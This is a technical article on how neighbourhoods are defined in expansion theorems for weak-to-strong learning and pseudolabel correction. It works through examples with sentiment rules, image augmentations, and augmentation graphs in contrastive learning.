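# Choosing the neighbourhood in expansion theorems for weak-to-strong learning: augmentations, paraphrases and embedding distance

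## What is a neighbourhood, and what must it do for a student to correct its teacher?

Weak-to-strong learning means training one model, the student, on labels from a less accurate source, the teacher. The teacher may be a smaller language model or a crude hand-written rule, and people use such teachers because correct labels take time and money to collect. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels because some of them are wrong. The student often ends up more accurate than the teacher, even on the examples the teacher labelled, although one would expect a student with enough capacity to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. This effect is called pseudolabel correction. Burns and colleagues (2023) found such effects widely when they trained strong language models on the outputs of weaker ones.

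Several theorems that explain how a student can correct its teacher assume that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. This assumption, called expansion, goes back to *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004), which used it to analyse pairs of classifiers that use different parts of each example and supply labels to each other. The theorems do not specify what makes two examples neighbours, and whether the assumption is believable for a given dataset depends largely on how neighbours are defined.

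### A teacher that knows two words

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate the setting with a teacher that judges the sentiment of a text from two words. If the text contains "incredible", the teacher labels it positive. If it contains "horrible", the teacher labels it negative. Otherwise the teacher abstains. (Assume that no text contains both words.)

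Texts with one of the two words are covered examples, and all others, such as "The plot drags", are uncovered. The covered review "The acting is horrible" is a good point because its pseudolabel and true label are both negative. "It is incredible that anyone paid for this film" is a bad point because the teacher labels it positive although the reviewer clearly disliked the film. Lang and colleagues also prove a bound for uncovered examples, but pseudolabel correction concerns only the covered ones.

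The teacher's mistakes here are systematic. The rule will mislabel the sentence about the paying audience every time, so more data will not average the mistake away. Theories that treat pseudolabels as true labels plus noise therefore fit this case badly, as do theories about how to combine several weak rules. For this two-word example, Lang and colleagues show that an earlier bound by Fu and colleagues guarantees a student error of at most 4α(1 − α) on the covered texts, where α is the share of those texts the teacher gets wrong. If the teacher errs one time in five, the bound is 0.64, more than three times the teacher's own error. A guarantee below α requires an assumption about how the mislabelled points relate to the correctly labelled ones.

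### Neighbours and expansion

N(x) is the set of inputs that count as neighbours of x, and N(U) is the set of all neighbours of the members of a set U. Lang and colleagues require only that N be symmetric, meaning that if x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x. They give two examples. One is the set of inputs whose embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent them) lie within a fixed distance of the embedding of x. The other, for texts, is the set of fluent paraphrases of x. Their proofs hold for any symmetric N, even an unreasonable one. A later paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), reuses the definition and also leaves N unspecified.

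Expansion is a relation between two sets, a set B to start from and a target set A. The pair satisfies (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B has

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

The left side is the share of A made up of neighbours of U, and P(U | B) is the share of B that U takes up. The expansion factor is c. With c = 0.5, a set that fills 40% of B must have neighbours filling more than 20% of A. The cut-off q is the size below which sets need not expand.

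For pseudolabel correction, B is the set of good points of one class and A is the set of bad points of the same class. In the example, B contains the negative reviews with "horrible" and A contains the negative reviews with "incredible". The formal condition starts from sets of good points and requires them to reach a proportionate share of the bad points. This direction is easy to get backwards, because the informal description is that bad points need good neighbours. Only the sets of good points that some student in the hypothesis class could generate have to expand. The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that the student's architecture and training can produce.

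A student is consistent at x if it gives x and every neighbour of x the same label. Lang and colleagues call this adversarial robustness over N(x).

### The theorem and why it holds

Fix one class and look only at its covered points. Let α be the teacher's error rate there, which must lie between 0 and ½. Let D be the share of these points on which the student's label differs from the pseudolabel, I the share on which the student is inconsistent, and E the student's true error rate, the quantity of interest. Theorem 4.1 of *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* then bounds the true error:

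E ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] · I

The term D measures how well the student has fitted its training labels, and training reduces it. The middle term is the teacher's error rate α, reduced by an amount that grows with the expansion constant c, and it becomes negative when c exceeds ⅔. The last term is a penalty for inconsistency, and its multiplier grows without limit as α approaches ½. Nothing on the right-hand side involves the student's accuracy on true labels.

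The bound holds under two conditions. The cut-off q must be below ¾(1 − 2α), so that expansion covers all the relevant sets. The share of points on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, which excludes students that have barely learned the pseudolabels.

Without any neighbourhood, the best one can say is E ≤ D + α. This is the triangle inequality: if the student is close to the teacher and the teacher is close to the truth, the student cannot be further from the truth than the two distances together. To see what neighbours add, take a student that is consistent everywhere, and let k be the share of points that are bad and that the student nevertheless labels correctly. The student disagrees with the teacher on each of these corrected points. It also disagrees with the teacher on every good point that it gets wrong. Since all disagreements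 together come to D, the student's mistakes on good points amount to at most D − k. Its mistakes on bad points amount to α − k. Adding the two gives

E ≤ D + α − 2k,

so each corrected point improves on the triangle inequality twice over, once because the student is right there and once because a disagreement spent on a correction is not available for a mistake.

Expansion gives a lower bound on k. By expansion, the good points that the student labels correctly have neighbours among the bad points of the same class, and by consistency those neighbours receive the same, true label. So the student corrects at least a share c · v of the bad points, where v is the share of good points that it labels correctly. The limit on disagreement guarantees that v is at least ¾, so k is at least ¾cα. Subtracting 2k from D + α gives the first two terms of the theorem. The full proof applies the same argument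 to students with some inconsistent points, which adds the third term.

A consistent student that copies a teacher's mistake may have to disagree with the teacher on neighbouring points. Suppose that "I find it horrible that anyone paid for this film" is a neighbour of the "incredible" sentence that the teacher misjudged. A consistent student that follows the teacher and labels the "incredible" sentence positive must also label the "horrible" sentence positive, where the teacher's label is negative. If a mislabelled point has many correctly labelled neighbours, copying the mistake creates more disagreement than it avoids, and a student that minimizes disagreement will do better to overrule the teacher. Lang and colleagues describe the same intuition when they say that correction occurs when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without incurring additional error.

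An earlier theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same mechanism but starts from the points where the student repeats the teacher's mistakes. If this set is large enough, expansion gives it an even larger set of neighbours of the same class that the teacher labelled correctly, and a consistent student must get those wrong too. The student would then disagree with the pseudolabels more than a student that made no errors.

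### Reach, label agreement, consistency

The proof uses N in different places for different things, and a neighbourhood that serves one of them well can fail another.

A neighbourhood must reach far enough that large sets of good points have neighbours among the bad points of their class. Otherwise c is zero, and the bound is no better than the triangle inequality.

The members of a neighbourhood must also share a true label. Lang and colleagues do not list this as an assumption, because they measure expansion inside one class, where all true labels agree by construction. But it matters for their consistency term, because consistency at x is a condition on all neighbours of x, whatever their class. A student can be both right and consistent at x only if those neighbours have the same true label as x. Wei and colleagues state the requirement explicitly as separation, which means that the true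 labelling is inconsistent on at most a small share μ of inputs.

The actual student must also be consistent, meaning that it gives neighbouring inputs the same label. Neighbours having the same true label does not ensure this. For example, a student that attends to single words may give opposite labels to two sentences that any reader would take to mean the same thing. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for that student, even though N is a sensible neighbourhood.

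Adding neighbours to N without removing any can raise c for a fixed collection of sets but cannot lower it, because no set U loses neighbours. It can also raise a given student's share of inconsistent points but cannot lower it, because the student has more neighbours to agree with. The same holds for the perfect student, so label agreement between neighbours cannot improve. If no input has any neighbours, every student is trivially consistent and no two neighbours differ in label, but c is zero. If every input neighbours every other, any single good point reaches all the bad ones, but the only consistent students are those that give every input the same label.

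When neighbours are defined by distance, the radius r affects both expansion and separation. If a set's neighbourhood consists of all points within distance r of it, c is at least exp(hr), where h is the Cheeger constant of the distribution, a measure of how hard it is to cut the class into two poorly connected parts. Wei and colleagues cite this result, which implies that the guaranteed expansion grows with r. (They measure both shares against the whole class, so their c can exceed 1.) In their own default definition, without augmentations, two inputs are neighbours when balls of radius r around them overlap, so separation requires different classes to lie more than 2r apart. A larger radius therefore increases expansion but narrows the range of datasets on which neighbours' labels agree.

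### Ten reviews

As a numerical example, suppose there are ten equally likely negative reviews. Eight contain "horrible" and are good points, and two contain "incredible" and are bad points, so the teacher's error rate α is 0.2.

Suppose first that each bad review has four good neighbours of its own, and that there are no other links. The ten reviews then form two separate groups of five. To find c, we take a set of good reviews and divide the fraction of all bad reviews that it reaches by the fraction of all good reviews that it contains. A set drawn from one group reaches one bad review, so its ratio is lowest when it contains all four good reviews in that group. It then has half of the good reviews and reaches half of the bad ones, which gives a ratio of 1. A set drawn from both groups reaches both bad reviews, so its ratio is lowest when it contains all eight good reviews, and is again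 1. Because the definition has a strict inequality, c can be any number below 1.

Let the student be consistent everywhere and disagree with the teacher on two of the ten reviews, so that D = 0.2 and I = 0. With c just under 1 the limit on disagreement is just under 0.35, and the student meets it. The theorem gives

E ≤ 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.1,

or strictly a hair above 0.1. That is half the teacher's error rate. The triangle inequality gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

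The gap arises because such a student has to give all five reviews in a group the same label. If it labels the group negative, it disagrees with the teacher once, at the bad point, whereas a positive label would make it disagree four times, at the good points. A student that fits the pseudolabels as closely as consistency allows therefore labels every review correctly.

Suppose we remove links until each bad review has only one good neighbour. Every bad point still has a good neighbour, so on a careless reading the assumption holds. But six good reviews now have no bad neighbour. They are three quarters of the good points, far above the highest permitted q (0.45 when α is 0.2), so the theorem cannot ignore them, and c is 0. The loss is real because training no longer gives the student a reason to prefer the correct label. In a linked pair of one bad and one good review, a consistent student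 disagrees with the teacher exactly once whichever label it picks. If it picks wrongly in both pairs, it disagrees with the teacher on two reviews and is wrong about four. That error rate, 0.4, equals the bound from the triangle inequality, so no better guarantee was available.

So more links are better, up to a point. Suppose that, in the example with two groups of five, one of the bad reviews is also linked to a positive review. A student that is consistent across this link gives both reviews the same label, and since they belong to different classes, it is wrong about one of them. If it is wrong about the negative review, a consistent student repeats the mistake on the four good neighbours and mislabels the whole group. If it is wrong about the positive review, the mistake spreads in the same way to whatever is linked to that review.

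The student can also label both neighbours correctly, which makes its labels inconsistent across that pair. Then one of the ten negative reviews is an inconsistent point, I is 0.1, and the theorem's last term adds (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.1, or about 0.07. The guarantee weakens from 0.1 to about 0.17. If the other bad review is also joined to a positive one, making two false neighbours and eight true ones, the guarantee becomes about 0.23. This is worse than the teacher's own error rate, even though the student labels all ten reviews correctly.

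This is harsh because the definition of consistency fails a point if the student labels even one of its neighbours differently. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which a point passes if the student gives a different label to at most a share η of its neighbours, weighted by their probability. By Markov's inequality, if the student gives a random point and a random neighbour of it different labels with probability γ, at most a share γ/η of the points fail this test. In exchange, this version needs a stronger expansion condition, which no longer counts everything in the target that is linked to a set U, only the smallest part of the target that still accounts for a share 1 − η of the weight of U's links.

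In the ten-review case with both false links in place, each bad review has five neighbours. If all reviews are equally likely, one disagreeing neighbour in five is a share of 0.2, so with η set to 0.2 every point passes and the inconsistency term vanishes. But requiring robust expansion weakens the guarantee. Consider a set containing all four good reviews from one group and one from the other. It has five links in all, and one may be removed. Without that link, the set reaches only one bad review, which is half of the target, while containing five eighths of the good points. The ratio is 0.8, the lowest for any set, and the guarantee for the student that labels everything correctly is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16. This is weaker than the 0.1 of the clean case but again below the teacher's 0.2. The guarantee can therefore tolerate false neighbours as long as true ones heavily outnumber them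 at nearly every point.

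## What neighbourhoods do image augmentations produce?

People who train image classifiers routinely crop, flip and recolour the training pictures, assuming that part of a dog photograph still shows a dog. Wei and colleagues build neighbourhoods from these augmentations. They choose a set of permitted augmentations and a small distance r in pixel space, and define B(x) as the set of all points within r of some augmentation of x. Two images x and x′ are neighbours when B(x) and B(x′) share at least one point.

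Without augmentations, two images are neighbours only if they are within 2r of each other, which is a small distance. Moving the camera slightly between two photographs of the same dog changes nearly every pixel, so the distance between the photographs can be large. If the augmentations include crops, the two photographs are neighbours when some crop of one closely matches some crop of the other. A photograph and its mirror image are also neighbours if flips are permitted.

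In this construction, a student is consistent at x if it gives x and every point of B(x) the same label. If a point z lies in both B(x) and B(x′), a student that is consistent at both images gives them both the same label as z, even though training never compared them. Lang and colleagues define consistency over the neighbours themselves, so one would first have to find them. This construction only requires augmenting each image and penalizing the student when its label changes.

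Adding augmentations enlarges every B(x), which can only add neighbours, so c rises or stays the same. Wei and colleagues suggest this may explain why more aggressive augmentation improves methods that train a model to represent two augmentations of an image alike.

### How far a small radius reaches

Wei and colleagues calculate the expansion factor for two artificial distributions. Neither involves augmentation, so B(x) is a plain ball in both.

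In the first, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every direction. The radius r is 1/(2√d), which makes two points neighbours if they are within 1/√d of each other. That is one standard deviation along any single direction. The class then satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion, which in their notation means that any set with at most half of the class's probability has a neighbourhood with at least 1.5 times the probability of the set. (The neighbourhood includes the set itself, so a factor of 1 would mean no growth.)

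The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets of probability p, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) has the smallest neighbourhood. Moving the cut outwards by one standard deviation raises the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.5 this gives 0.84, a factor of 1.68, and smaller sets grow by larger factors. Tripling the radius moves the cut by three standard deviations. A set with 16% of the class then grows to about 98%, slightly more than six times as much, so the class satisfies (0.16, 6)-expansion.

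Such a small radius can be enough because each class is thin in any one direction, and a point needs to move in only one direction to cross a flat cut. With d = 10,000, neighbours lie within 0.01 of each other, while two random members of the same class are about 1.4 apart because small deviations add up over 10,000 directions. Different classes can also lie close together. Separation holds with high probability if the class means are some constant multiple of √(log d)/√d apart, and for d = 10,000 that expression is about 0.03. An algorithm that grouped nearby points would fail on such data, since members of one class are much further apart than the class centres are.

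The second example is closer to pictures. Each class consists of the outputs of a generator, a function that turns a d-dimensional Gaussian vector into a point in a larger space. The generator may stretch or shrink distances by at most a factor of κ, so vectors within 1/√d of each other produce outputs within κ/√d of each other. With r = κ/(2√d), the outputs therefore inherit the expansion of the Gaussian, which is (0.5, 1.5) at this radius and (0.16, 6) at three times the radius. For r to be small compared with the data, κ must be well below the fourth root of d. With d = 10,000, κ must be well below 10, so the generator cannot distort distances much.

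The proofs cover smooth classes with plain balls as neighbourhoods. Wei and colleagues do not derive a value of c for real photographs with crops and flips, and the theoretical case for augmentation is only that it can add neighbours.

### Neighbours that nobody collected

In both examples, the population expands but the sample does not. If training points are 1.4 apart and neighbours must be within 0.01, no two training points are neighbours in any sample of realistic size, so a set of training points has no neighbours in the sample except itself. Wei and colleagues expect the same of real training sets. Any chain of neighbours connecting one dog photograph to another passes through possible pictures that are not in the training set.

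This does not undermine the theorem, because the theorem needs only two facts about the student: how often it disagrees with the teacher, and how often it is inconsistent over B(x). One can estimate both from a sample, one image at a time, even if the sample contains no pair of neighbours. Wei and colleagues use a generalization bound for neural networks to extend the estimates to the population. The gap between sample and population shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n images, and it is larger for networks with large weights or for students whose labels come close to flipping. Once the student is consistent on most of the population, expansion applies to the population, which includes images outside the sample.

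A nearest-neighbour method, by contrast, passes labels from one collected image to another, so it needs the sample itself to be connected. The number of images this requires grows exponentially with the dimension. A training set with no pairs of neighbours is evidence against using such a method, but not against expansion.

### What a label change costs

Theorem 4.3 of Wei and colleagues turns expansion into a guarantee. The teacher must err on less than a third of every class, and every set no larger than its worst class error rate must expand by a factor of more than 3. If the teacher's error rate is α, the student's error rate E satisfies

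E ≤ [2/(c − 1)] · α + [2c/(c − 1)] · μ

Here μ bounds the share of points whose B set crosses a class boundary, and c is the smaller of the expansion factor and the reciprocal of the teacher's highest per-class error rate. The bound applies to a student that minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its inconsistency.

Take c = 6 and a teacher that errs on 15% of each class. The Gaussian example with the tripled radius allows this, because it expands for sets of up to 16%. Wei and colleagues first prove an inequality for every possible student, which for these numbers reads

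E ≤ 1.4D + 2.4I − 0.15

where D and I again stand for the student's disagreement with the teacher and its inconsistency. The perfect student disagrees with the teacher on exactly the 15% that the teacher gets wrong, and it is inconsistent on at most a share μ. For this student the right-hand side is at most 0.21 + 2.4μ − 0.15, or 0.06 + 2.4μ. A student that minimizes the right-hand side cannot end up with a larger value, so its error is at most 0.06 + 2.4μ too.

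A student that reproduces the teacher exactly has D = 0 and E = 0.15. The same inequality then requires I to be at least 0.125, which means the student is inconsistent on at least one image in eight.

With μ = 0, the theorem guarantees that the error falls from 15% to at most 6%. The bound rises to 15% at μ = 3.75%, and above that it no longer guarantees an improvement. More expansion would hardly raise this limit. In general, the bound beats the teacher only if μ is below α(c − 3)/(2c). Since c cannot exceed 1/α, this limit is at most α(1 − 3α)/2, which peaks at 1/24 when the teacher's error rate α is 1/6. So for any teacher and any set of augmentations, the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement once μ reaches 4.2%.

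### A search for neighbours among generated pictures

Expansion is hard to observe among pictures that nobody has collected. Wei and colleagues therefore replaced real photographs with the output of BigGAN, a neural network that turns a random vector and a class name into a picture. They could inspect any part of this population, because any vector yields a picture and a small change to the vector yields a similar one.

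BigGAN generates images like those in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The experimenters merged some of these classes into ten broad ones (dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, cat, truck, fruit, fungus and boat) and used BigGAN to generate 1,000 pictures of each at 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier they trained on these pictures reached 93.74% accuracy. It served as the teacher, so the bad points are the 6.26% of pictures it misclassified.

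They then took 200 pictures from each broad class and looked for a bad neighbour of each. They started from the vector that had produced the picture and adjusted it over 2,000 steps of gradient descent, trying to keep the new picture close to the original while making the teacher less likely to classify it correctly. The generator could have produced every picture along the way.

For 20% of the pictures, the search ended at a misclassified picture within a distance of 19.765. The experimenters judged the pictures in each pair to be very similar. The nearest pictures in a training set of 100,000 generated images were much further away, as expected for a sample rather than the whole population. With balls of radius half of 19.765 as the B sets, the bad points make up 6.26% of the population and their neighbourhood makes up about 20%, a ratio of 3.2.

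This is barely above the required factor of 3, and it describes a single set. Expansion is a condition on every subset of the bad points, and some group of odd mistakes might have no good neighbours even if the overall figure stayed at 20%. Even if every subset expanded as much as the whole set, a factor of 3.2 with μ = 0 would lower the guaranteed error only from 6.26% to 5.7%. But gradient descent can miss neighbours that exist, so the true ratio may be higher.

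The pairs are also further apart than Wei and colleagues' description suggests. They equate the distance with an average change of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But 0.024 is the squared distance divided by the number of pixels, so it is a mean square. The corresponding root mean square is about 0.15 per pixel, or 0.09 for each of a pixel's three colour values.

In the second half of the experiment, a student learned from the teacher's labels on 10,000 further pictures per class. Its training included virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small pixel change that most alters a model's output and penalizes that change in output. The student reached 95.69% accuracy. It correctly classified 67.27% of the pictures that the search had found the teacher to misclassify. This figure excludes pictures within distance 1 of their starting point, because the teacher may have already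 misclassified the starting point. The closer a picture was to its starting point, the more often the student corrected the teacher's error. The student's training set contained neither these pictures nor their starting points, so the student also corrected errors outside its training data.

Expansion predicts this pattern, but the pattern may also have another cause. The search targeted one classifier's mistakes, and a second classifier might avoid many of them merely because it is a different network. A student trained without the consistency penalty would have shown how many, but the experiment did not include one.

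Using a generator also biases the test towards finding expansion. BigGAN maps a continuous space of vectors to pictures, much as in the manifold example, so the pictures of each ImageNet class are connected by construction. Real photographs of boats may fall into groups with few images between them, and BigGAN may fill those gaps or leave out the rarer kinds of boat. The experiment makes it plausible that many mistakes on natural-looking pictures have correctly labelled neighbours, but it cannot establish this for real photographs. It also does not test crops or flips, because its B sets are plain balls.

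Wei and colleagues tested the consistency penalty on real images, training a teacher on one dataset and a student on the teacher's labels for another. When the teacher had learned handwritten digits and the student had to read digits on coloured backgrounds, the penalty raised the student's accuracy from 60.7% to 79.8%. Between two collections of small photographs, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. These are single runs, and the datasets differ in other ways, but this pattern would be expected if small pixel changes connected few photographs, which is the reason for wanting augmentations.

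### When a crop changes the label

A tight crop of a car can look just like a photograph of a wheel, and "car" and "wheel" are separate classes in the example that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, use to explain why augmentation harms some classes. Training then attaches the label "car" to wheel-like pictures, and the classifier starts to call wheels cars. Their diagnosis is that strong augmentation makes the distributions of two classes overlap. This is almost word for word the condition under which Wei and colleagues would call a car and a wheel neighbours, so experiments on class-level harm are indirect evidence about label agreement. (They use true labels, with no weak teacher involved.)

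The harm to individual classes can be large. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with random crops. As they lowered the minimum crop size from 100% to 8% of the image area, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%. Random crops also lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared random crops with a fixed central crop and found that random crops hurt 12.3% of the classes. "Cassette player" lost 22 points on average and did worse with random crops in all 25 comparisons.

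Some of this loss comes from the labels rather than the crops. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects but carry one label, and some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the classifiers with labels that accept every plausible answer. Under the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points when the crops were strongest. Under the new labels, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11. The loss for "barn spider" disappeared, and the strongest crops gave the best result.

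A competing explanation is that anything that simplifies a model lowers its accuracy on some classes. Balestriero and colleagues found similar class-level losses from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that does not alter the images and so cannot change their labels. The architecture also matters. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, random crops failed to improve 4.5% of the classes for ResNet-50, 1% for a small vision transformer, and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. If label changes were the only cause, these figures would probably be closer together, since the crops are the same.

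What remains after these corrections still looks like a failure of label agreement. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the worst-affected classes by type:

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained distinctions | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Ambiguous classes | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
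| Unrelated classes | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Only the ambiguous classes are harmless, because either label is correct. A crop of a graduate that keeps the mortarboard but removes the gown changes the image's class but not its label. Crops of a towel and a pillow may show the same white cloth. Colour jitter and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen transformations, often affect pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the concern to methods that combine two training images into one.

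Turning off augmentation for the classes it harms lowers their accuracy further. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes was 53.9% with standard crops and 43.0% when those classes were not cropped. Wei and colleagues' construction helps explain this. Cropping the car images is what makes wheels and cars neighbours, so leaving the wheel images uncropped does not remove the overlap. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried weakening the crops for up to 50 classes to which the model had begun to assign other classes' images, such as "car" in the example. This raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. In weak-to-strong learning, however, the true classes of the training images are unknown, so one would have to choose the crop strength by pseudolabel, which is wrong for exactly the images that need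 correcting.

Another option is to use augmentations that keep the object in view. *ForAug* (2025) describes a method that separates objects from their backgrounds and recombines them, with control over the object's position and size. Such augmentations could connect pictures of similar objects in very different places, though the method was designed to improve classifiers and reduce their biases, not to measure expansion. A classifier may still be inconsistent when the object stays in view. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports a test on 96,051 tight crops around ImageNet objects, in which two strong classifiers, EVA-02 and DINOv3, lost 33.5 and 32.3 points. Widening the crops to include more of the surroundings recovered about 10 points.

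ImageNet data give a rough estimate of μ for ordinary random crops. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, sampled 100 crops from each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, using the standard range of 8% to 100% of the image area. They found that 8% of the crops missed the labelled object entirely. Since every picture supplied the same number of crops, at least 8% of the pictures must have had such a crop. If a crop without the object counts as a change of label, μ is at least 8%, about twice the highest value at which Theorem 4.3 can guarantee anything. For the teacher that errs on 15% of each class, with c = 6, the theorem's error bound would be 25%.

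That premise is debatable, because it is unclear what the true label of a patch of lawn should be. But training on crops that do not match their labels measurably lowers accuracy. When Yun and colleagues used a stronger classifier to label each crop by what it showed, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 77.5% to 78.9%. Using the same classifier to give each picture a single label did not improve accuracy.

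The estimate is so damaging mainly because μ counts a picture as a failure if even one of its permitted crops crosses a class boundary, however rarely that crop comes up in training. The definition of a neighbour also ignores how often a crop occurs, so two pictures that share a single rare crop count as neighbours just as two that share most of their crops do. Weighting edges by how often augmentations coincide would distinguish these cases.

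## What does the augmentation graph add to the idea of overlapping augmentations?

The augmentation graph, whose edges reflect how often augmentations coincide, comes from the theory of contrastive learning, a way of training a model on images without labels. The model, called an encoder, turns each image into an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of two random augmentations of the same image (a positive pair) and pushes apart the embeddings of augmentations of independently drawn images (a negative pair). To see what the encoder has learned, researchers usually freeze it and train a linear probe on labelled examples. These probes classify surprisingly well, given that the encoder was trained only to recognise augmentations of the same image, without labels showing which photographs contain the same kind of animal.

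HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, explain this success with the augmentation graph. Its vertices are all the augmented images, or views, that the population can produce. If A(x | x̄) is the probability that augmenting the original image x̄ yields the view x, the edge between views x and x′ has weight

w(x, x′) = E[A(x | x̄) · A(x′ | x̄)],

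where the average runs over random originals x̄. This is the probability that two independent augmentations of one random image turn out to be x and x′. All the weights add up to 1, and the weights at a single view x add up to w(x), the probability of drawing x as an augmentation of a random image.

### Two images and one shared view

Conductance measures how well a set S of views is connected to the rest of the graph:

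φ(S) = (weight of the edges that leave S) / (total weight of the views in S).

Equivalently, if we draw a random view from S and augment its original again, the conductance is the probability that the new view falls outside S.

Suppose there are two equally likely images. Each has two private views, which only it can produce, and they have one view in common. Each image produces the shared view with probability ε and each of its private views with probability (1 − ε)/2. Let S contain the private views of the first image, whose total weight is ½(1 − ε). The only edges leaving S connect its private views to the shared view, and their total weight is ½(1 − ε)ε. Dividing this by the weight of S gives a conductance of ε.

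Half of re-augmentations leave S when ε = 0.5, but only one in a thousand does when ε = 0.001, so the connection is then very weak. Under the plain overlap rule of Wei and colleagues, the two images are neighbours for every ε above zero.

### From the graph to an embedding

Spectral clustering divides a graph into groups by representing each vertex with its entries in a few eigenvectors of the graph's matrix. HaoChen and colleagues use the normalized matrix Ā, whose entries are w(x, x′) / √(w(x)w(x′)). Its largest eigenvalue is 1. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 1 have similar entries at vertices joined by heavy edges, so they pick out groups with few connections between them. The matrix has a row for every possible view, so it is too large to write down for real images, but minimizing the spectral contrastive loss recovers its leading eigenvectors without constructing it.

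The derivation starts from the problem of approximating Ā by FFᵀ, where F has one row per view and k columns. By a classical theorem (Eckart–Young–Mirsky), the F with the smallest squared error consists of the k leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation. Now write the row for view x as √w(x) · f(x), where f(x) is the encoder's embedding. The squared error becomes the sum, over all pairs of views, of

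[w(x, x′) / √(w(x)w(x′)) − √(w(x)w(x′)) · f(x)ᵀf(x′)]².

Multiplying out the square gives one term that does not depend on f, one in which w(x, x′) multiplies −2f(x)ᵀf(x′), and one in which w(x)w(x′) multiplies (f(x)ᵀf(x′))². But w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as a positive pair, and w(x)w(x′) is the probability of drawing them independently. Apart from the constant, the error is therefore

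L(f) = −2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²],

where (x, x⁺) is a positive pair and (x, x⁻) a negative one. Both averages can be estimated by sampling pairs, so training never needs the graph. The encoder that minimizes L differs from the leading eigenvectors only by a positive factor for each view and an invertible linear map, and neither affects what a linear probe can predict. In experiments, encoders trained with this loss matched or beat several standard contrastive methods.

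In the two-image example, Ā has the eigenvalues 1 and 1 − ε, and the rest are zero. An encoder with two dimensions gives the first image's private views the embedding (1, 1), the second image's private views (1, −1) and the shared view (1, 0), up to rotation. An encoder with one dimension gives every view the same embedding. Neither result depends on ε, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1, but ε does set the eigenvalue of the eigenvector that separates the two images. When a larger graph has more such eigenvectors than k dimensions can represent, the encoder drops those with the smallest eigenvalues first. It therefore merges images that often share views and keeps apart those that rarely do.

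### What a linear probe can recover

Let δ be the error rate of the best classifier that predicts an original image's true label from a view alone. If images from different classes can produce the same view, this classifier must sometimes be wrong, so δ measures how much the classes overlap after augmentation.

The guarantee also depends on how easily the graph can be divided into parts with few edges between them. Among all divisions into i non-empty parts, the sparsest partition is the one whose highest conductance of any part is smallest, and ρᵢ is that conductance. In a graph with m well-connected clusters and few edges between them, ρₘ is close to zero. A division into m + 1 parts has to cut through a cluster, so ρₘ₊₁ is larger.

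HaoChen and colleagues prove that, for r classes and an embedding with k ≥ 2r dimensions, the best linear probe has an error of at most δ / ρ², up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here ρ is the value for a partition into ⌊k/2⌋ parts.

The proof is short for two classes. Let g be the best classifier from the definition of δ, with labels 0 and 1. It gives two views of one image different labels with probability at most 2δ, because at least one of those labels must be wrong. So g rarely changes along an edge, and any such function consists mostly of leading eigenvectors. The part of g outside the first k eigenvectors has a mean square of at most δ / (1 − λ), where λ is the eigenvalue numbered k + 1, so some linear function of the embedding approximates g with at most that mean squared error. Cheeger's inequality, which relates eigenvalues to conductance, then allows ρ² to replace 1 − λ in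 the bound.

If the two images in the example belong to different classes, the best classifier must guess on the shared view, so δ is ε/2. With one dimension, λ is 1 − ε and the bound on the mean squared error is ½, which is useless. With two dimensions, λ is 0 and the bound is ε/2. HaoChen and colleagues let the probe classify an image by a vote over its views, which gets both images right when ε is below ½. A rare false connection therefore adds little error, whereas under Wei and colleagues' separation condition at least one of the two images counts as a failure however small ε is.

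The 8% of random crops that miss the labelled object gave only a lower limit on μ, which would be 100% if every picture had such a crop. But these crops can add at most 8 percentage points to δ, and probably fewer, because a classifier can often guess the object from its surroundings.

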